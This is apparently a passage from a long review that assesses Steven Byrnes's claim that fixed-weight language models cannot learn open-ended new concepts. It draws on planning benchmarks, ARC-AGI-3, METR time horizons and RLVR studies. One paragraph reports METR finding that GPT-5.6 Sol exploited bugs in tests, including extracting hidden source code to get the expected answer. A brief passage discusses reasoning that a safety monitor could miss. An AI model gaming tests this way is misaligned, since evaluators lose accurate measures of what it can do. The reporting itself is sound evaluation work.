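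Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. It would be expensive, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove much of physics, statistics and computer graphics, so the model might fail because it was generally weaker.

Byrnes suggested a more practical test in an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would be worse than he was at using it. A good version of the test would give the agent a year's worth of programs and error messages as well as a manual, since Byrnes would have learned from those too.

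For now his evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work report that language models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas, and the models tend to struggle with large private codebases that resemble nothing online. This all fits his theory, but other theories could explain it too, because good data helps any learner and people also struggle with unfamiliar codebases.

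One commenter worried that someone could have used the same reasoning ten years earlier to rule out something models now do. An expert who spends eight hours on a software task learns a little about the code, so a sceptic might have said no transformer could imitate her. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining things they already knew, without learning anything new. He may be right, but this answer would let him explain away almost any success after the fact. The linear-algebra experiment is better in this respect, because the developers decide in advance what to leave out of the model's training data.

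### A box sealed for a century

Byrnes's other thought experiment takes literally a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing the datacentre, giving its inhabitants a virtual world to explore, and opening it after the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would have created new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he thinks language models with fixed weights would not have, however long their context windows.

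In the interview with Liron, Byrnes extended the argument to millions of language models over thousands of years. He said that humans invented science, technology and a $100 trillion economy over a similar period, without anyone supplying new training data. One commenter objected that people did receive new data, through their eyes and ears. But Byrnes's box includes a virtual world, so the models would also have something to observe.

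The experiment separates making a discovery from building on it. Byrnes told Liron that language models might invent schemes, a central concept in modern algebraic geometry, if all the necessary ideas were already available. He doubts that they could then spend months working with the concept and building further concepts on it if it existed only in the context window. One impressive discovery would therefore not refute him, but a long series of discoveries, each depending on new concepts from the one before, would be much harder for him to explain.

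Real language models aren't sealed in a box with fixed weights, because companies train new ones every few months and can include earlier models' output in the training data. A line of models might therefore accumulate knowledge even if no single model could. If the models in the box could retrain themselves in the same way, only Byrnes's claim about closed systems would imply that they'd fail. That claim is therefore probably the most important of the five for forecasting, though he has argued for it least.

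### A million steps, 17 bits at a time

The main reply to Byrnes is that a language model can write notes and read them, so it does not have to learn everything in one forward pass.

A transformer processes text in layers. For each token, a layer uses what the layer below has calculated for that token and the tokens before it. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but it can move down only through the token that the model writes at the end of a forward pass, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this makes chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

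When a model with 100 layers produces one token, no chain of calculation can be longer than 100 layer steps, however much text is in the context window. If it writes 10,000 tokens, the longest chain is 100 × 10,000, or a million layer steps. The deep Q-network made a million updates, each of which takes several layer steps, so the model could match it, in length alone, by writing somewhat more than 10,000 tokens.

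But each written token carries little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, a token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, and usually much less because most words are fairly predictable. All 10,000 tokens together carry at most about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. By comparison, if each layer uses 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, it holds 160,000 bits for a single token. A learner with a million 16-bit weights stores 16 million bits in them, so the model would need about a million tokens to write them all out once.

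A language model keeps some of the activations that each layer calculated for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, so it does not start from scratch with each token. If each of 100 layers stores 2,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each, the cache grows to 4 gigabytes after 10,000 tokens. One critic of Byrnes argues that adding to this cache differs little in principle from updating the weights, since both change how the model processes the next token.

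*From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) gives an example of a transformer using stored activations to plan. Fang trained the transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. It saved intermediate calculations in its memory of earlier tokens and used them when choosing an action. This strategy did not match standard model-free or model-based planning.

The store has limits, though. Since the weights are fixed, the text determines everything in the store, so it saves the model from repeating work but adds no information. Each layer can also read only its own part, so layer 5 can use results that have been through four layers of processing, but nothing deeper. If the model works out a difficult idea at layer 90, layer 91 can use it while processing the next token, but the early layers can't unless the model has put the idea into words.

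Byrnes and this critic agree on how the architecture works but disagree about how much a model's own notes can help it learn. The critic imagines a model that writes an explanation of matrices suited to its own early layers, so that later forward passes can absorb the idea quickly. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations, notice when one has not helped, and try another. Byrnes replies that the textbooks already contain explanations, and that the model's notes just make the textbook longer. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and he thinks no text could take a model that had never seen linear algebra through the whole sequence of concepts in one forward pass.

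The argument depends on how many new concepts build on one another in sequence and how many layers a model needs to absorb each one. Nobody has measured either number. If each concept takes ten layers, a 100-layer model could manage a sequence of ten. Good notes might shorten the sequence. For example, someone who understands arrows and stretching can get a rough idea of an eigenvector before learning determinants, by thinking of it as an arrow that a transformation stretches without turning. But a rough idea may not be enough to prove new theorems.

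The critic concedes that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it. He also argues that AI may not need this kind of learning to automate AI research, because the concepts of statistics, machine learning and computer science are already well developed and leave many easy improvements to make. If so, Byrnes could be wrong about how far language models will get even if he is right about linear algebra.

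### How deep current models are

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, because a safety monitor might miss unwritten reasoning. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest calculation between one readable step and the next. They count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, so the totals are much larger than the model's number of layers.

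For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models analysed, the upper bound on consecutive operations is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context window. Doubling the window therefore adds only 8 operations to the bound. With the full context window, the bound is 4,490 for that model and 11,662 for the largest one. Byrnes is therefore right that a longer context window allows more input but adds hardly any consecutive steps to process it.

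Models have also not become much deeper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar measure has grown slowly across models with public weights. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so depth per token cannot have been what limited them on most tasks. Byrnes would attribute the improvement to better weights, and his critics would attribute more of it to longer reasoning.

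The limit depends on the architecture. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each token to the next, the longest chain grows with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues say that full-bandwidth transformers, a proposed design that also passes internal results forward, could greatly increase depth. DiffusionGemma, which revises its text repeatedly before finishing it, is already a borderline case. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth bound is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the intermediate versions do not count as readable, but only 1.1 times if they do.

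Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle store the billion weights of another learner and update them as it ran. He has a "rather strong belief" that this would never happen in any practical way relevant to AGI, because training would not produce such a network and running it would be hugely inefficient. This claim goes beyond the argument about the limit on layers, and he does not explain his reasons in detail.

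### What mathematicians have proved

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) proved in *Agentic In-Context Learning* that transformers with fixed weights can approximate a wide class of learning algorithms, including Q-learning, as closely as one likes over a set number of interactions. The number of layers in their construction grows at most in proportion to the number of interactions. A thousand interactions could take on the order of a thousand layers, so the theorem does not show that a 100-layer model could imitate a learner over a million interactions. It doesn't rule this out either, because another construction might need fewer layers.

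Wu and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate three algorithms. One was Q-learning, in which each update builds on earlier ones, and the other two mainly accumulate evidence. When the tasks became longer, the imitation of Q-learning got worse by more than the other two imitations did. One would expect this pattern from Byrnes's argument, though the tasks were small and artificial.

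In another experiment, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose which tools to consult before answering a question. When they rewarded it only for the final outcome, its choices came to resemble the optimal strategy of updating probabilities after each result and planning ahead. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to learn from evidence it gathers itself, without further changes to its weights. But the model made only a few tool calls per question, and the prompt included each tool's reliability. Byrnes already accepts that models can learn this much in context.

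Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, come closer to the dispute about notes. They studied temporal-difference learning, in which a program predicts future reward and corrects its predictions as it goes. The program multiplies a list of features of each situation, x, by a list of weights, w, to get a predicted value. At each step it updates the weights as follows:

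new w = w + α × the average of (reward + γ × next value − current value) × x

Here α sets the step size and γ sets how much later rewards count. Xie and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can perform exactly this update each time it writes a step of its chain of thought. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much data is in the context. They also proved that this solution gives the lowest possible training loss, so ordinary training should tend toward it.

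So a shallow network with fixed weights can run a long learning process by writing down its progress. However, each step of this chain of thought contains the full list of weights being learned, rather than a single word. Even ten weights at 32 bits each take 320 bits, almost 20 times what a token can hold. The network also starts with a suitable list of features, whereas Byrnes doubts that a model could form new concepts. The proof shows that notes can work if they hold everything the learner needs, but it doesn't show that ordinary text can do so.

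### Algorithm distillation

Researchers have also tried to teach transformers to learn by training them on records of other programs learning. In the DeepMind paper *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks and saved each program's full history, from its first attempts to optimal play. They trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories, then froze its weights and gave it new tasks.

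One of the tasks, Dark Room, uses a 9 × 9 grid. The agent has 20 moves, cannot see the goal, and earns a reward whenever it is on the goal square. It then returns to the centre and tries again with the goal in the same place. The transformer improved over repeated attempts and learned from less experience than the program it had imitated, though that program did slightly better in the end. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, failed to learn in most of the tasks. The context window had to cover two to four attempts for the first transformer to learn nearly optimal play.

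*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation for this result than a transformer learning reinforcement learning by imitation. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in the location of the goal, so a transformer could succeed by returning to wherever an earlier attempt ended in a reward, and wandering if none had. This also explains why expert play was poor training data, since experts always reach the goal and their records do not show what to do after a failure.

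This explanation fits Dark Room well, but it fits a test with slot machines less well. The odd-numbered arms usually paid more during training, while the even-numbered arms usually paid more in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. It had learned to respond to evidence that contradicted its training, although on this task it only had to keep track of which arms paid out.

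Byrnes thinks the whole field confuses learning a task from a teacher with learning how to learn. Suppose someone watches a friend take 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game, then beats it in two. They have learned the boss's weak point, not a better way of learning. He proposed an easy experiment to tell these apart: cut off the recorded histories well before the teacher reaches its best, and see whether the student goes on to do better than anything it saw. Laskin and colleagues ran their programs until the programs played optimally, so their main results cannot be used to tell which kind of learning occurred.

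He made the same complaint about *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which used a different kind of network. He said none of the four learning curves in its opening figure showed the student outperforming what it had seen from the teacher. A commenter offered another paper as a counterexample, but later conceded that that paper's student had probably trained on better play than the graph showed.

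Byrnes called the field a "dumpster fire" after reading three of its papers, a harsh verdict on so small a sample. His proposed experiment is still good, because it tests the open-ended improvement he says is missing. Another commenter reported a small result of roughly the right kind, in which a recurrent network trained to imitate 50 steps of a slot-machine strategy kept learning until step 100. That is only twice the number of steps it was trained on, and the task can be solved by keeping a tally.

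Newer methods can handle longer histories. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) uses one transformer to compress old experience into a fixed amount of memory and another to choose actions. This system matched the final performance of standard algorithm distillation with a much shorter context window. Long learning histories therefore take less computation to use, but the result does not show that the system can outperform the learning algorithm it was trained to imitate.

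### Which steps are established

The table distinguishes between conclusions that follow from proofs about transformers and Byrnes's inferences about future language models. "Plausible" means a step is supported by some evidence or a good argument, and "conjecture" means it rests mainly on judgement.

| Step | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The number of layers limits consecutive steps in one forward pass | Proved for standard transformers | Information cannot move down through the layers |
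| Fixed weights can run some learning algorithms | Proved | Wu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues give constructions |
| Language models get their abilities mainly from imitation | Plausible | Pretraining does most to narrow down their behaviour, but later training adds much of the usefulness |
| Predicting a deep network after millions of updates takes about as much work as running them | Plausible | Nobody knows a general shortcut |
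| Imitation cannot teach open-ended learning to a model with fixed weights | Plausible | No distillation result discussed here clearly shows a student surpassing its teacher |
| RLVR and other meta-learning cannot teach it either | Conjecture | A model might learn to write notes that work |
| Context cannot replace weights for many interlocking new concepts | Plausible for current models, conjecture for future ones | Nobody has measured how many layers a new concept needs |
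| Language models cannot train useful new concepts into themselves | Conjecture | Byrnes has not published an argument for it |

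## Tests of reasoning, planning and long tasks

In 2022, Byrnes found planning mostly or totally absent from popular machine-learning algorithms. He meant a rich ability, like that of a shopper who rearranges her trip as she goes because she understands cause and effect. Other researchers made a narrower claim at about the same time, that language models could not reliably find a sequence of moves that leads to a goal. This claim was much easier to test, and the tests supported it for about two years.

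### Blocks in disguise

The usual test was Blocksworld, an old exercise in which a program turns one arrangement of lettered blocks into another. The program can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can hold only one at a time and cannot move a block with another on top. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that earlier language models did badly because they had to keep track of the whole arrangement over many interdependent steps and recover when a move made a later one impossible.

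Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues included Blocksworld in PlanBench, a set of planning tests they released in 2022. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), their problems include 600 with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third.

Even that score might have overstated its planning ability, because the internet contains a lot of text about stacking blocks. PlanBench therefore has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object, and unstacking becomes "feasting". A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so it does equally well on both versions. If a language model can solve the plain problems but not the disguised ones, it is probably relying on familiar wording rather than working out what each move does. Before September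 2024, no language model had solved even 5% of the disguised problems.

That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that o1 solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger plain problems that needed at least 20 moves. So o1 could solve problems that earlier models could not, but it still depended on familiar words and short plans.

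Newer models depend on them much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including blocks, deliveries, lifts and box-pushing puzzles. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools, checked every plan with a program, and made a disguised copy of each problem by replacing all the names with random strings. For comparison, they ran several conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

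| Solver | Plain problems solved, out of 360 | Disguised problems solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when they were disguised, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Recognising familiar puzzles does not seem to have helped Gemini much. In its written reasoning, it often recognised a puzzle from its structure alone in four of the eight domains and never in the other four, but the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group.

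Conventional planners still have some advantages. They solve many of these problems in seconds on one processor, and they are much better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require. In Rovers, one of the eight domains, Gemini solved only 16 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, a well-known method that avoids most of the search. But the models also produced some valid plans of more than 200 steps, which they could not have done by matching phrases.

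### Games without instructions

A planning problem of this kind comes with its rules written out, but a shopper has to learn how the world works. The ARC-AGI tests come closer to requiring that kind of learning. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first of them to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists best scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

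ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that in the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by late July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

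ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model used a compact algebraic shorthand to record the rules it had inferred, the positions of objects and its planned moves. When ARC Prize let it write code, Astra built a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it discovered them, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. This is planning with a learned model of the world, at least in the ordinary sense.

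Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it won.

The result depends partly on what Astra could remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in another setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. With reasoning switched off, the gap was wider (35.2% against 96.7%). This bears on the argument about whether a model's notes can hold everything it has learned. Astra's visible notes evidently left out something useful, but OpenAI does not show outsiders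 the hidden state, so nobody can tell from these scores whether longer notes would have been enough or Astra needed information in a form other than words.

Developers have argued about which setup is fair. After Opus 5 took the lead in July, OpenAI replied that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat it with two extra settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that he would allow general settings that any customer can use but forbid anything built for the test.

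ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite goal, which the player has to discover. Success at them is good evidence that a language model can learn unfamiliar rules and plan with them during a game, but it doesn't show much about how well the model would handle work that takes weeks.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of how well AI models handle longer tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

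METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats took about an hour, and the longest task took 30 hours. To time the tasks, METR recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, but METR's researchers estimated the lengths of some tasks that nobody had timed.

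Each model tries each task about eight times, and a program marks the results. METR then fits a curve to them:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when x is zero. This happens when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

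GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on these tasks. Models usually succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If GPT-5's 80% horizon was five times shorter, the curve implies an 80% chance of success on a 27-minute task and about a 25% chance on an eight-hour one. But its success depended heavily on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

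The horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. In 16 of its failures, o1 gave up too soon, although it was failing at harder tasks. Much of what early models lacked on Blocksworld was the ability to recover from a bad move, so this evidence supports the planning results.

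In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period stayed close to seven months, but it fell to 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 although the model had not changed, which shows how much the figures depend on the choice of tasks.

The next month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January that the record would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but she already thought that forecast much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the test now had too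 few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability.

METR now regards any estimate above 16 hours on this set as unreliable. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The estimates also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

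METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Some of the cheating took a fair amount of planning, though not the kind METR was trying to measure. Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

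In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's summary of the update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

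Critics of the time horizon have objected mostly to what people infer from it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that we can't learn anything about reliable performance from the graph. He is right that the bar is low, because a worker who fails half the time needs a lot of supervision. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so reliability was improving as well.

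In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it took its human timings from a small, biased sample of its peers. The tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues had found that models do worse on messier tasks, but that they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

The choice of whom to time may matter even more. In a METR test using repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the models' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

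### Real jobs

OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest a similar discount. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon inside the company was therefore no more than a few hours, although METR's most cautious estimate for an OpenAI model released months earlier was 11 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that time-horizon charts are badly misleading and that the gap between them and real work is growing.

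Naam is persuasive about the gap, but the same data show rapid improvement. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Both percentages at least doubled over the next seven months.

The Remote Labor Index tests work further from programming, using real freelance projects that clients paid for in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

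An increase from one project in forty to two in five is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only do exercises. But a freelancer who met the professional standard on only two jobs in five would soon lose their clients. Each project also comes with a brief, so someone else has already decided what needs doing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. An employee has to understand what colleagues want and produce work they can rely on, which automatic scoring measures poorly.

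### What reinforcement learning added

Laboratories got most of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During this training, models increasingly check steps, abandon dead ends and try other methods, because attempts that include these behaviors succeed more often.

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because it was the same before and after. Corrêa and colleagues likewise think that specific training in reasoning probably explains why GPT-5 solved 205 of their plain planning problems and GPT-4.1 only 20.

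*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so easily.

Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and to the software around the model. These probably do help with long programming tasks, but they cannot explain the planning results, because Corrêa and colleagues gave the models no tools.

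Some of the improvement doesn't depend on writing out long chains of reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Forecasters using the same tests and data up to April 2026 had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra's layers still limit how many consecutive steps it can take, as Byrnes says, but it does much more within that limit than the forecasters expected.

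Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities it gained in pretraining. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.99¹²⁸).

Training can make a model far more useful but narrow what it can do. The model may solve more problems on a single attempt (pass@1) but fewer when given k attempts at each (pass@k). Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises this to 90% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the other half. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would solve nearly all 100 and the trained one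 only 50.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read some of the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems. They found that it had produced at least one sound solution to most of them.

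Yue and colleagues also found that a model could gain new abilities by training on a stronger model's reasoning, which is a form of imitation learning. Reinforcement learning in these experiments instead made models more reliable. This fits Byrnes's view that language models get their abilities mainly from imitation.

Other experiments produced conflicting evidence. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. Its single-attempt score on the logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. It gained least where the original model was already strong, and on some mathematics tests its advantage shrank or disappeared when both models were allowed many attempts. So Yue and colleagues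 may have found little new ability partly because they studied subjects that pretraining covers well.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, questioned the measure. A competition answer is often a single whole number, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning if it gets enough attempts. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR kept its lead on recent competition problems up to 1,024 attempts. The result depends on how well the judging model spots errors.

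None of these studies can fully settle the question, because whether an ability counts as "new" depends on the choice of k. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 1,024 attempts will find a solution only about 0.1% of the time. Training that raised the chance to 50% could accurately be described either as producing a new ability, by any practical pass@k test, or as adding 19 bits to whatever pretraining had contributed, by Byrnes's way of counting bits.

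Training also cannot reward a success that never happens. But a model can practise on easier problems first, and what it learns there may raise its chance of solving harder ones from, say, one in a million to one in a hundred, which is often enough to train on them. If this can continue for many rounds, the abilities a model has after pretraining do not limit what it can eventually learn. The pass@k studies above are weak evidence about how far reinforcement learning can go, because they used fairly small models and much less reinforcement learning than leading laboratories now use. They do support a modest form of Byrnes's view, in which imitation supplies most of the raw material and reinforcement learning most of the improvement since 2024.

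### Do models improve only where companies buy data?

Byrnes has another explanation for the high scores, that the models have seen something similar. He told Liron that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything on the internet, in books, or in data that companies have commissioned.

*AI in 2025*, a general review of that year's progress, reaches a similar view. Models improved at what developers had optimised them for, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at everything else. Its low-confidence guess is that the apparent progress was equal parts real general ability, test material leaking into training data, training aimed at benchmarks, and narrow training on useful tasks. According to the review, it was still unclear after two years of work how well reinforcement learning on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that no program can check.

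Recent ARC-AGI results show that a high score on one kind of new problem can be a poor guide to performance on another. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which use grid puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to cope with novelty, these models should have done better at the games. Their developers may have trained them on similar grids, or the games may require exploration and memory skills that the grids do not.

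METR's judgement tasks support the objection more directly. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check either kind of work, so the objection predicts that models will be weak at both.

However, progress has not been confined to coding and mathematics. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons. In line with the objection, the amount of suitable data can explain the different horizons. The similar trends are harder to explain this way, unless companies have been buying data for all of those domains at once.

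The Remote Labor Index also rules out a simple division between code and everything else, as do OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running its models. Private software of this kind may be unlike most public code, which would fit Byrnes's explanation, but it may also just be harder to write.

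The disguised planning problems and ARC-AGI-3 come closest to a fair test, because the models could not have seen the problems before. Corrêa and colleagues generated new ones, and ARC Prize keeps the games used to score Astra private. Companies could have trained their models on thousands of similar games after the first ones came out in March, but the models would still have had to work out the rules of games they had not seen. That is a real ability, and similarity to the training data explains it only if "similar" covers almost any small game with fixed rules.

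The objection is hard to test when people stretch it this far. Companies rarely publish what data they buy, so a sceptic can explain any success or failure by assuming that suitable data did or did not exist. Sceptics could make the objection fairer by naming in advance a kind of work that no company has commissioned data for, and predicting that models will stay poor at it as they improve elsewhere. Designing useful evaluations is a reasonable candidate, at least until someone builds a training set for it.

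### What is left of "cannot plan"

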